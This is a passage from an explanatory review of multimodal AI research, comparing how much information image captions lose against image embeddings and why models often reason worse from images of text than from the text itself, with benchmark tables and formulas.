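| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 88.9 | 56.5 | 32.4 | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

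Replacing the image with GPT-5's captions loses roughly one in eleven of the answers that were correct with the image. With LLaVA-OneVision's captions, the loss is more than one in three. Both models are over a year old as of December 2026, and newer ones may well write better captions.

A model's accuracy from images does not reliably predict the quality of its captions. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are within half a point of each other when they answer from the image, but ten points apart when the reader has only their captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision are 1.1 points apart on images and about 17 apart on captions. For GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision, the differences are 9 and 32 points. *CaptionQA* merges the last two comparisons when its introduction describes a difference of about 1% growing to as much as 32%. No pair of models in the table has both of those differences.

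Captions lose the most information on embodied scenes for all seven models. They lose the least on shopping pages, except for Claude's captions, which lose slightly less on documents. A shopping page is designed to make a few facts about one product obvious, and many of those facts already appear as text. A kitchen filmed by a robot has no such focus, and people rarely describe the facts needed to act in it, such as which way a handle points.

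The partial credit makes it possible to estimate what went wrong in the embodied scenes. A captioner's score exceeds its accuracy only by the credit for declined questions, so dividing the difference by 0.30 gives the approximate share that the reader declined:

| Captioner | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 34 | 9 |
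| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48 | 42 | 10 |

The share of wrong answers hardly varies between these captioners, so they differ almost entirely in how much they leave out. Claude's captions of robot scenes are far less complete than GPT-5's, but not much more misleading. This distinction matters in a real system because a language model can request another look at the image when it detects that a fact is missing, but it will act on a false one.

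### Longer captions and checklists

Asking for a more detailed caption improves accuracy, but only up to a point. Yang and colleagues tried several prompts on 24 captioning models. Asking for a "very short caption" produced about 21 words on average, and "Describe this image in detail" produced about 317. Accuracy, averaged over 25 categories of question, was 33.8 points higher with the detailed captions. Asking for a "very long and detailed caption" produced about 471 words but added only 0.35 points.

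Some changes were larger than that average, in both directions. On embodied scenes, the longest captions raised accuracy from 48% to 55% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 57% to 61% for Claude, but lowered it from 84% to 80% for GPT-5. Evidently, models that leave a lot out of their captions can gain from being told to write more, while models that already write fuller captions have less to gain and more room for mistakes.

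Switching from short to detailed captions helped most with text on shopping pages and specialised document content, and least with embodied scenes. GPT-5 answered 98% of the embodied questions correctly from the image, and Claude, the lowest-scoring of the seven models, answered 86%. These results don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that robot scenes need visual understanding "beyond current model capabilities". The models can usually find the details when a question points to them, but when they write a caption, nothing indicates that someone will need to know which side of the box the papers are on.

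Yang and colleagues also gave captioners a checklist of information to cover, such as colour, position and containment. This produced the longest captions, at about 650 words, but accuracy fell in 23 of the 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. On documents, the reader's accuracy with GPT-5's captions dropped from 89% to 65%. In the example they show, GPT-5 wrote a brief phrase under each heading and left out much of the content that its ordinary description had contained.

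Yang and colleagues suggest that the checklist may also push captioners to invent details. For GPT-5's document captions, omission explains far more of the damage, since the share of questions the reader declined to answer rose from 3% to 24%. The checklist barely affected Claude, so the problem may be more with how particular models follow this kind of instruction than with checklists in general. A checklist also guides the captioner much less than question-aware captioning does, because it lists dozens of topics but none of the actual questions.

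### What else the gap contains

In *CaptionQA*, GPT-5 answers from the image and Qwen2.5-72B answers from GPT-5's caption, although the paper describes the caption test as the same model answering through its own captions. The 9.2-point gap therefore combines whatever information the caption lost with any difference in ability between the two models.

The second part is probably small. Yang and colleagues gave four candidate readers the same sample of captions, and Qwen's accuracy of 69.0% was only slightly below GPT-5's. They chose Qwen because it was about a hundred times faster. But a slight difference still matters when the gap is small. If GPT-5 could answer two more questions per hundred from its own captions, its gap would shrink by about a fifth, while the same improvement would hardly change LLaVA-OneVision's gap.

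The measured loss depends on the language model's prompt as well as on the model itself. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) compares two prompts for Qwen3-14B, one of which adds an instruction to imagine what the scene in the caption would look like. In some of the paper's examples, this addition led the model to the right answer from the same caption.

The choice of questions also affects the gap. Most questions entered the benchmark because GPT-5 and Gemini had answered them correctly from the image, which helps explain why both score near 98% with the image and somewhat inflates their gaps. But people also rewrote or discarded questions that the two models flagged as unsuitable for testing captions. If those questions were about things that are hard to put into words, the benchmark underestimates what captions lose.

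Every question also counts equally, whether or not anyone would need the answer. One of the hardest is whether the quality figures next to some video frames are to the left or right of their rows, and none of the models' captions led to the right answer. Leaving out the position would not matter to someone who only wanted the figures.

### The same reader for images and captions

A cleaner test keeps the reading model fixed and changes only its input. Kim, Min and Jung (2026) ran this kind of test on the memories of AI agents in *Read Before You Use*. An agent that works for a long time stores screenshots and notes, and may later have to answer a question about what it saw. Converting the screenshots to text would make them easier to store and search, but the captions would have to be written without knowing the question.

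Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small multimodal model, as the reader. Their 245 questions were about recorded sessions in which agents used computers, acted in simulated worlds or kept track of someone's daily life. The dataset included a reference description of each image. For comparison, Qwen3-VL-4B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote captions of three to six sentences and were told to include visible text, numbers and the state of the scene. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, judged whether each set of memories still contained enough information to answer the question.

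| What replaced the images | Enough information (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original images) | – | 53.9 |
| Reference descriptions | 100 | 75.6 |
| Captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.3 | 48.6 |
| Captions by GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 46.9 |
| Nothing, but Qwen3-VL-4B's captions added | – | 52.1 |

Replacing the images with model-written captions lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and adding captions to the images didn't help. However, the 5.3-point drop with Qwen3-VL-4B's captions is only 13 questions out of 245, so chance could account for a good part of it. The reference descriptions' advantage of 53 questions is much harder to attribute to chance.

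However, the way the questions were selected favored the reference descriptions. Kim and colleagues started with 535 questions that the model couldn't answer without any memory. They kept only the 245 for which GPT-6 Luna judged the memories sufficient when reference descriptions replaced the images. This selection guaranteed the 100% in the table, and the 75.6% comes from questions chosen because these descriptions contained the answer.

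Some of the descriptions also interpret the picture for the reader. For example, one question asks which visual clue shows that a decision sketched on a whiteboard was still being worked out. The reference description mentions crossed-out resignation dates, which are visible in the picture, and adds that they make clear this was not "a neat final framework". That addition is an inference, and it practically answers the question.

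The selection distorts the comparison between the two kinds of text less. If the reader answered 75.6% of questions correctly when the text contained enough information, and none otherwise, it would score 50.9% with Qwen3-VL-4B's captions and 46.0% with GPT-4o-mini's. The actual scores were 48.6% and 46.9%. This rough calculation suggests that the captions did worse than the reference descriptions almost entirely because they lacked information the questions needed, and that the reader used the information it did have about equally well with both kinds of text.

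The images are a different case, because the model often failed to use the information in them. Kim and colleagues broke each question into the facts needed to answer it and asked the model about each fact separately. Across four kinds of memory, the model missed both the full question and at least one fact in 21–22% of cases. In another 29–32%, it got every fact right but still missed the full question. When Kim and colleagues replaced the memory with only the list of facts, the model answered about 89% of this second group correctly.

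They then trained the model, first on questions about single facts and then on full questions. On a separate set of 2,073 questions, with the relevant memories supplied, its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.3%, the same as GPT-5-mini's. Accuracy on facts found in images rose from 60.9% to 69.8%, although the training left the vision encoder and connector unchanged. At least some of the visual details that the model had missed must therefore have been in its embeddings already. If a caption omits a detail, training the language model that reads it can't recover that detail from the caption.

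### What captions leave out

Many of the missing details are small parts of an otherwise well-described scene. One of Kim and colleagues' questions is what appears beside the mouse cursor on a Windows desktop. The answer is a small loading spinner. GPT-4o-mini's caption listed the wallpaper, the time, the date and several applications by name, but not the spinner. In a scene from the game Minecraft, both captioners described the tree overhead and the contents of the toolbar, but neither mentioned the seeds in the player's hand.

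*CaptionQA* shows which kinds of detail are most at risk. These are average scores across all the captioners, with partial credit for declined questions:

| Images | Subject of the question | Score (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | The scene as a whole | 82.3 | 14.7 |
| Everyday | Whether an object is present | 77.7 | 4.3 |
| Everyday | Properties of objects | 69.0 | 32.5 |
| Everyday | Spatial relations | 62.8 | 30.6 |
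| Documents | Content | 79.0 | 20.6 |
| Documents | Layout and structure | 64.7 | 23.7 |
| Embodied | What activity is going on | 82.5 | 18.1 |
| Embodied | Objects, their states and positions | 65.3 | 36.7 |

Captions convey the type of scene and what is happening in it much better than the exact state and arrangement of its objects. Among properties, colour and size scored about 75%, and texture and material about 55%. For the red mug on the counter, a caption is more likely to include the colour than how full the mug is.

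Scores were lowest on questions about spatial relations. In everyday photographs, they were about 88% for the type of scene, but 58% for relative position, 52% for orientation and 45% for distance. Embodied captions seldom described the camera's viewpoint or gave cues to depth. One reason may be that the number of relations grows much faster than the number of objects. Ten objects on a counter make 45 pairs, and a caption describing how each pair is arranged would be unreadable. A captioner has to choose a few, and without the question it has little information about which ones will be needed.

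Captions can also be correct but too general. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, had three multimodal models write detailed captions for 7,349 photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds. A language model then tried to identify each animal from its caption. It identified the species almost every time, but the breed only 40.5% of the time from Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, 19.3% from InternVL3-8B's and 15.1% from LLaVA-v1.6-7B's.

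Jia and colleagues treat the difference as information lost in conversion to text, but the captioning model may never have recognized some of it. The experiment didn't score the same models on identifying breeds directly from the photographs. If Qwen3-VL-8B can't tell a Birman from a Ragdoll, the conversion to text isn't what lost the breed. The results also combine captions that name no breed with captions that name the wrong one.

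General naming also makes loss harder to count. In *Vision-Free Retrieval*, Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) checked how many of the objects labelled in COCO photographs appeared by name in the generated descriptions. COCO's labels cover 80 object types, and 69% of the labelled objects were named. A program searching the descriptions for COCO's own terms would therefore have failed to find nearly a third of the objects. The descriptions may have mentioned some of them in other words, because the check required the exact name: "man" wouldn't count as "person", nor "sofa" as "couch".

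Those same descriptions were good enough for finding pictures. Ntinou and colleagues replaced each image with a detailed description and a list of its objects, then trained a text model with 0.3 billion parameters to match these to search queries. On the Flickr30K dataset, the model ranked the right picture first for 79.2% of queries, compared with 79.5% for OpenCLIP, which has 2.5 billion parameters and uses the images themselves. On COCO, the text model was slightly ahead, with 52.7% against 51.3%.

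The queries in these two datasets are captions written by people, which tend to mention the same prominent things as a generated description, so omitted details rarely matter. Adding the object list raised the untrained model's score on Flickr30K from 66.4% to 69.5%, while doubling the maximum length of the description made no real difference. Ntinou and colleagues expect larger losses for crowded scenes and small objects.

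### Wrong details

Sometimes a caption replaces a missing detail with a false one. Qwen3-VL-4B's caption of the Windows desktop described the spinner at the cursor as a gear icon that probably indicated settings. A reader asked about the cursor would have no reason to doubt this. GPT-4o-mini's caption doesn't mention the spinner, so a careful reader would decline to answer.

Such errors are often about the properties of objects. *ZINA* (2025) sorts the false statements in captions by GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL into six types. Errors about properties such as colour, size and shape made up 34–37% of the total for each model, while errors about relations between objects made up only 7–11%. The share for relations may be low because captioners describe few of them. Captions did badly on *CaptionQA*'s spatial questions, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that captioners are good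 at relations.

Wrong details seem to be a bigger problem than missing ones in document captions, at least with the best captioner. When Qwen read GPT-5's document captions, it declined only about 2% of questions and got about 7% wrong. Some of those errors must be Qwen's own, but a document has many similar numbers and labels, and a caption that puts one in the wrong row still looks complete. Fixing such errors requires more accurate transcription, since a longer caption would only give the captioner more numbers to misplace.

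### Unseen or unsaid

A caption can lack a detail because the model didn't detect it or because the model detected it but left it out. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) uses follow-up questions to distinguish these cases. When a description omits an important object, the researchers ask the model whether it can see anything near a particular landmark, then ask it to name the object. They count it as a detection error if the model can't find the object, and as a recognition error if it finds the object but names it incorrectly. If the model names the object correctly, it was able to see the object but left it out of the description.

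In a chain, a follow-up question can recover a detail that the captioner detected but left out, but not one that it can't detect. The high scores from images in *CaptionQA* suggest that most of the details missing from its captions were detectable but left out. But most of the benchmark's questions are ones that two strong models could answer from the image, so few are likely to be about details too small for those models to detect.

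*ZoomGain* (2026) targets such details by comparing what models describe in a whole image with what they describe after zooming in on part of it. It turns the additional facts into questions. On 300 image regions, models answered these questions well from the zoomed-in view, but got only 37–53% right when given the full image with the region marked by a red box. They got 73–79% right on ordinary questions about the same regions. The box showed where to look, so most of the failures must come from models being unable to make out the detail at that size.

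This may be one reason why follow-up questions added so little in *Be My Eyes*, where the perceiver always went back to the same image. In *ZoomGain*, training models on the details that zooming revealed raised their accuracy by about 15 points on the full image but only 1.3 points on the close-ups, so they had mostly learned to see the details without zooming.

### Training captioners to lose less

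Jia and colleagues trained captioners to be more specific without using questions or human labels. Their method uses the caption as a search query in a large collection of captioned images. A vague caption such as "a mug" matches the captions of very different pictures, while "a red mug filled to the brim with black coffee" should bring up pictures that resemble one another and, if the caption is accurate, the original photograph.

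The first part of the reward measures how similar the retrieved images are to one another:

$$\text{GRC}(c) = \left\| \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \tilde v(x_{r}) \right\|$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $x_r$ is the image ranked $r$ in the search results, and $\tilde v$ gives an image's embedding, scaled to length 1. Jia and colleagues retrieve five images. The average of the five embeddings has length 1 if they all point in the same direction, and $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, if they are all at right angles to one another.

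This part alone could reward a caption that is specific but false, because "a blue teapot with a broken spout" also brings up a consistent set of pictures. The second part therefore measures how similar each result is to the original image $v$, giving each result half the weight of the one above it:

$$\text{QIR}(v,c) = \sum_{r=1}^{K} \frac{1}{2^{\,r-1}} \cos\big(\tilde v(v), \tilde v(x_{r})\big)$$

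The captioner writes five captions for each image, and training favours those with the highest total reward. Jia and colleagues tested the results against human descriptions of 500 COCO images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on questions about relations between objects rose from 23.8% to 44.2%. Most of this gain came from the second part of the reward, which added 17.4 points by itself, compared with 0.9 for the first part.

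The trained captioner also named more of the objects in the human descriptions, 75.9% instead of 55.7%. However, a slightly smaller share of the objects it named were correct, and on another set of 500 images that share fell from 84.6% to 79.3%. The training reduced omissions but increased wrong details, which may do more harm than good when the language model can't check the image. Like CLIP's training, the method gives little reward for details that existing captions seldom mention.

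The question-based reward in *CapRL++* doesn't need a collection of captions to search. The paper also reports that when training relied on a subjective preference between captions instead, the captions became shorter and shorter until the model's entire output was ":description".

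## Why do models often reason better from text than from an equivalent image?

Multimodal models usually answer more accurately when given content as text than when given the same content as an image, a difference researchers call the modality gap. The image embeddings may contain everything needed to answer, so the gap is in how much of that information the model can use. The gap ranges from zero to more than 60 percentage points, and on some documents models do better with the image.

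The cause of this gap matters when choosing between captions and embeddings. A model that can't tell what a picture shows needs better vision, from its own encoder or a separate captioner, but a different prompt or some extra training may be enough for one that recognises everything and answers with too little reasoning.

### A perfect description against embeddings

In *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, an early controlled comparison, Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024) gave written descriptions of computer-generated scenes to Flan-T5, a text-only model. They gave the images to BLIP-2, which feeds image embeddings into the same Flan-T5. Flan-T5 alone scored about 6 to 7 points higher than BLIP-2 on CLEVR, whose scenes consist of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 17 to 18 points higher on PTR, which shows furniture built from coloured parts. They also report that GPT-4 with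 text scored about 17 points higher on CLEVR than its multimodal version, GPT-4V, with images, so the smaller CLEVR gap seems specific to Flan-T5.

The text in this test was a perfect reference description, taken from the records that the rendering software had used to draw the scene. For one CLEVR image, it gives the colour, size, shape, material and 3D position of five objects, and their rotation to as many as 15 decimal places. It also lists which objects are left of, right of, in front of and behind each of the others. The model can answer one of the questions, whether anything else has the same shape as the big metallic object, by comparing a few entries. No captioner working from pixels would write such a description. BLIP-2's language model received the image only as 32 vectors from the connector, so some details may never have reached it.

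The results for different types of question fit this explanation. On CLEVR, text helped most when the question asked whether an object existed or what one of its properties was, which the model could look up in the text. The exception was counting, where BLIP-2 did better from the image than Flan-T5 did from the text, and the two versions of GPT-4 were about equal. Nagar and colleagues suggest that visual cues help with counting, but Flan-T5 may also have been bad at keeping a tally over a long list.

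When the multimodal models were given both the description and the image, BLIP-2 did about as well as Flan-T5 with the description alone, and GPT-4V did about 2 points better than GPT-4. The image did no harm, but it added little to a complete record of the scene. In a similar comparison on GQA, a dataset of ordinary photographs, Flan-T5 scored 78.7% from text and BLIP-2 scored 56.8% from images. The reference descriptions in the agent-memory test had the same kind of advantage over screenshots.

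### Pictures of things and pictures of words

Newer tests try to keep the content the same and change only its form. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in multiple-choice exam questions with generated pictures. For example, a question about how many mugs fit on a shelf might show pictures of a mug and a shelf in place of those words. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points (19.6 on average). In the nine models examined more closely, the drop averaged 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more.

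Hua and colleagues then separated two possible causes. If image input itself were the problem, a picture of the printed word "mug" should do as much damage as a picture of a mug. For most models it did far less:

| Model | Text (%) | Pictures of the words (%) | Pictures of the things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
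| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Pictures of words lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points in seven of the nine models. The other two, LLaVA-OneVision and the smallest model, InternVL3-1B, lost nearly as much with pictures of words as with pictures of things, so they seem to have trouble with any image in the middle of a sentence. Adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, which rules out the longer input as the cause.

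For the stronger models, most of the loss comes from working out which concept a picture stands for. Some of that difficulty comes from ambiguous pictures. A picture of a mug, for example, could also mean "coffee", "drink" or "handle". Two people asked to pick the intended concept from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. If a tenth of the pictures were unclear, and these were spread at random, nearly four in ten questions would contain at least one. But the models, unlike the two people, could use the rest of the question. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 5.8 points, so the pictures can't be very misleading in context.

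Unfamiliarity probably contributes too, because sentences with pictures in place of nouns are rare in training data. When Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 such examples, its gap narrowed from 23.2 points to 16.7. Training on the same examples in plain text widened the gap to 26.8 points.

Other benchmarks turn the whole question into a picture of printed text. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,500 questions, two-thirds of which also come with an ordinary image. Among open models, NEO-9B-SFT scored 31.0 points lower when the question was a picture, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored only 0.3 lower. Among closed models, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6. Because the gap varies so much between models, it can't be an unavoidable result of image input.

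### Whether the models can read the picture

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to weak recognition of printed text. Small lettering lowered scores in their tests, and a handwriting-style font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, from 68.5% to 64.5%. But the model scored 76.0% when the question was ordinary text, so switching from text to a clear image of it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, more than the change of font did. When questions were shown as images, Ovis2.5-9B, another model in the benchmark, lost 1.0 point on questions about what an image shows, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on questions needing specialist knowledge. If the model couldn't read the questions, its score on the first kind should have dropped sharply too, unless the specialist questions contain more notation that is easy to misread.

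Printed text allows a direct check, because the model can be asked to copy it out. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave four models the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as text and as images. In a third condition, each model first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcript. This splits the gap in two:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{text}} - \text{acc}_{\text{image}} = (\text{acc}_{\text{text}} - \text{acc}_{\text{transcript}}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{transcript}} - \text{acc}_{\text{image}})$$

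The gap between a model's text and image scores has two parts. The first is the loss from transcribing the image, and the second is the further loss when the model answers from the image instead of its own transcript. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 50.9% from text, 52.9% from its transcripts and 39.9% from images, so the first part of its 11.0-point gap is −2.0 points and the second is 13.0. When the other three models transcribed first, they also scored within half a point of their text scores or slightly above them. On average, the four models scored 7.2 points lower from images than from text.

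Lau and colleagues add that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong from the image. This is weaker evidence against misreading as the cause than it looks, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and gets about 122 of the 500 wrong even from text. It got 144 wrong from images, including 11 that it had also mistranscribed, so misreading could explain up to half of the 22 or so extra errors. The transcript scores are more convincing, although a model may read a problem more carefully when it has to copy it out than when it starts solving it immediately.

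Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found something similar with handwriting. Handwriting lowered accuracy more than any other font they tried, yet the two models whose transcriptions they checked got only 1–6% of the words wrong. The models weren't significantly more likely to answer a problem incorrectly when they made more errors transcribing it. That check used only 50 problems from each dataset, so it could have missed a modest effect.

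### Answering without working it out

Sun and colleagues think models do less reasoning when the input is an image. They tested seven models on text and on images of the same text. The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of them from text and 30.7% from images. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images, which is enough for an answer but not for the working.

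Several other results suggest that accuracy fell because the model left out its working. When it transcribed each problem first and solved it in a separate step, it scored 94.8%. Pixtral-12B gave short answers to GSM8K problems in both forms, and scored 3.8% from text and 8.1% from images. Short answers are evidently not limited to images, even if they are more common there. When a prompt told Pixtral-12B to write out the problem and then solve it, its score from images rose to 75.9%.

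Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95.1% from text and 94.9% when both the instruction and the problem were in the image, but only 4.5% when the problem was in the image and the instruction was typed. It could clearly read the problems, so the typed instruction probably made the task look like ordinary visual question answering, for which training data mostly has one-word answers.

Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors from text and 16.7% of those from images, while the shares for faulty reasoning and missing knowledge hardly changed. This is consistent with a model skipping its working, though shares of errors don't show how often each kind occurred.

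They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to images with the correct solutions it had written for the text versions. Its accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. The vision encoder didn't change during this training, so the embeddings must already have contained the information needed to solve the problems. Training only the encoder raised accuracy to 85.3%, so better embeddings also seem able to get the model to work through a problem step by step, without retraining the language model.

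A single explanation is hard to square with how much the gap varies, even within one model. All of these scores are for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Test | Image | Text (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | Printed question | 93.6 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia) | Screenshot of the page | 95.0 | 84.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Printed question | 43.8 | 35.0 |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | Printed question | 78.4 | 71.0 |
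| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Printed question | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| ARC (school science) | Printed question | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| QASPER (questions about papers) | Pages of the PDF | 53.3 | 70.8 |

The MATH-500 scores are from Lau and colleagues and the rest from Sun and colleagues. The gap on MATH-500 is less than 5 points, even though its problems are harder than GSM8K's and missing working should therefore do more harm. This is probably because Lau and colleagues included an instruction to reason in every prompt. They also report that differences in response length don't account for the gap they found. Answering without working therefore probably explains the very large gaps, but not the 5 to 10 points that remain when a model does write out its working.

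That smaller gap persists in newer models. Lau and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in July 2026. On average, the models scored 2.5 points lower with images than with text on MATH-500, and 7.5 points lower on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the smallest drop on GPQA Diamond, from 82.0% to 77.8%.

On QASPER, all five models that Sun and colleagues tested did better with images than with text. They attribute this to the many PDF pages in the models' training data. The images also covered only the relevant pages of each paper, which may have made the answers easier to find. However, five of the six models tested on Wikipedia screenshots did better with the text, so images of realistic pages don't always give better results.

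### What training on images of text improves

If models reason worse from images because they fail to apply skills they already have, training them on images of text should also improve their reasoning from other images. Lau and colleagues tested this with a method called TIGER. For each model, they collected mathematics problems that it solved from text but not from an image of the text, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from the images. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on the text versions of the same problems.

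Image training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 82.4%, and text training raised it to 79.3%, so most of the gain came from practising the mathematics. The gap between image and text training was much larger on MathVerse, which uses geometric diagrams. Image training raised the score there from 54.5% to 65.8%. Text training included no diagrams but still raised it slightly, to 57.5%.

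The benefit was smaller for images less like a page of mathematics. On RoboSpatial-Home, which asks about the positions of objects in rooms, the four models gained 0.6 to 2.6 points. The training by Sun and colleagues didn't significantly change scores on MMMU-Pro questions in which a screenshot contains both the question and its figures. When a model fails on a photograph of a cluttered scene, its tendency to reason less from images is probably not the only cause.

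### Separate pathways for images and text

Other research compares the parts of a model that handle image and text versions of the same task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three multimodal models five tasks in both versions, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version of each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components that reproduces at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions, and individual neurons. On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components.

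Different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the image and text circuits. Swapping the components that process the question had little effect, although only 12% of them were the same. Swapping those that produce the answer also had little effect. But when they swapped the components that process the picture or the list, performance fell to the level seen with randomly chosen components. Models therefore handle the question and the answer in equivalent ways for both formats but process the content differently, so low overlap alone isn't the problem.

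Image embeddings also became more similar to the embeddings of the matching text as they passed through the layers. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happened too late, after the model had copied information from the image to the positions of the question. To test this, they ran each image through the model once, saved its embeddings from the later layers, and ran the model again with those embeddings inserted into earlier layers. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap without any training.

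The gain varied a lot. Pixtral-12B improved by 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, but Qwen2-VL-7B improved by only 0.3 points at recalling facts about people and landmarks in pictures. Nikankin and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and report the best one, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Part of the gain could also come from the extra computation, although the same procedure helped less with text in 79% of cases, which is evidence against that explanation.

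Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, propose a reason for the delay. Word embeddings start out with little meaning and gain it from context, layer by layer. A vision encoder has already processed the image embeddings, so they are rich in meaning from the start, as Krojer and colleagues also found. On this account, the early layers mainly build up the meaning of the text, and the model uses the image only near the end. In PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model with 18 layers, image embeddings changed little over the first ten layers, and attention to them peaked at the second-to-last layer.

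The experiments are less conclusive than the account suggests. In one, Shanbhag and colleagues overwrote image embeddings in the last three layers with versions from early layers. The model's output hardly changed, whereas doing the same to the text changed it drastically. They take this to mean that the image embeddings stay the same until the model retrieves them. But the output would also hardly change if the model had already taken what it needed from the image. The text they overwrote also included the position from which the model produces its answer, which could explain the drastic change. In another experiment, they disabled the attention heads that focus most on the image. With 20 heads disabled, the share of captions judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but the share of questions answered correctly stayed at 68%.

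Shanbhag and colleagues also didn't compare accuracy on text and images, and they used only 100 to 200 samples for most analyses. Their account could explain why inserting later embeddings into earlier layers helps, but it doesn't yet explain how much accuracy a model loses when it works from an image instead of text.

### Choosing a reader

Training on images can damage a model's handling of text, so a multimodal model is not necessarily the best reader for a caption pipeline, even though it does well with text in these results. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave text-only exam questions from MMLU and ARC to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built on. Vicuna answered 53.9% correctly and LLaVA 39.8%.

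LLaVA was also a worse judge of its own answers. To measure this, Kim and colleagues used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. The error was 0.42 for LLaVA and 0.20 for Vicuna. LLaVA was right only 40% of the time, so if it was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 82%. Two other ways of measuring confidence gave much smaller errors, but LLaVA's were still about 70% larger than Vicuna's.

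Overconfidence is a serious fault in a language model that reads captions. Given the caption "a red mug on a counter" and a question about whether the mug has room for milk, the model should have low confidence and request another look at the image, but a model that is 82% confident will answer anyway. A developer can test for this by removing a necessary detail from some captions and checking whether the candidate model's confidence drops.

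LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so current models may lose a different amount. Kim and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in a Qwen-based family, but Moonshot AI found that Kimi K2.5's text abilities recovered during its training on images. Some of LLaVA's loss was also easy to repair. Kim and colleagues trained a small module to produce made-up image embeddings from the question, and LLaVA's accuracy rose to 62.2%, above Vicuna's. They attribute the gain to imagined pictures, but the module was trained on 2,000 questions from the same benchmarks, so it may mainly have taught LLaVA how to answer exam questions. The safest choice of reader is the model that does best on captions like those it will receive, which may be the original text-only model.

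### Real captions in place of images

Kim and colleagues also replaced real images with descriptions from a captioning model, and LLaVA did worse with the descriptions than with the images. On 4,500 questions from VQA, an earlier version of VQAv2, it scored 88.3% with the image and 72.3% with the description.

They then had an image generator draw a new picture from each description. With this picture in place of the description, LLaVA scored 84.4%. The generator had only the description to work from, so any detail it added was a guess about what such scenes usually look like. Some of those guesses may have been right, but much of the 12-point recovery probably came from LLaVA being better at using a picture than a paragraph. The modality gap can evidently reverse for a model with weak text skills.

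None of the tests in which text does better compares an image with an ordinary caption of it. Nagar and colleagues used perfect records of each scene. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer after captions had replaced the pictures, which ensured that the captions were sufficient. An image of printed text is unusually easy to caption because a transcript can preserve every word. The tests do show that models often fail to use information that their embeddings contain.

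Even transcription can lower the score of a model that already handles images well. On GSM8K, transcribing first raised InternVL3-8B's score from 42.5% to 87.9% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.5% to 68.2%. InternVL3-8B's successor, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 95.3% from both text and images, so a developer who switched to it would no longer need a chain for these problems.

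## What happens when a robot plans from a description of what its camera sees?

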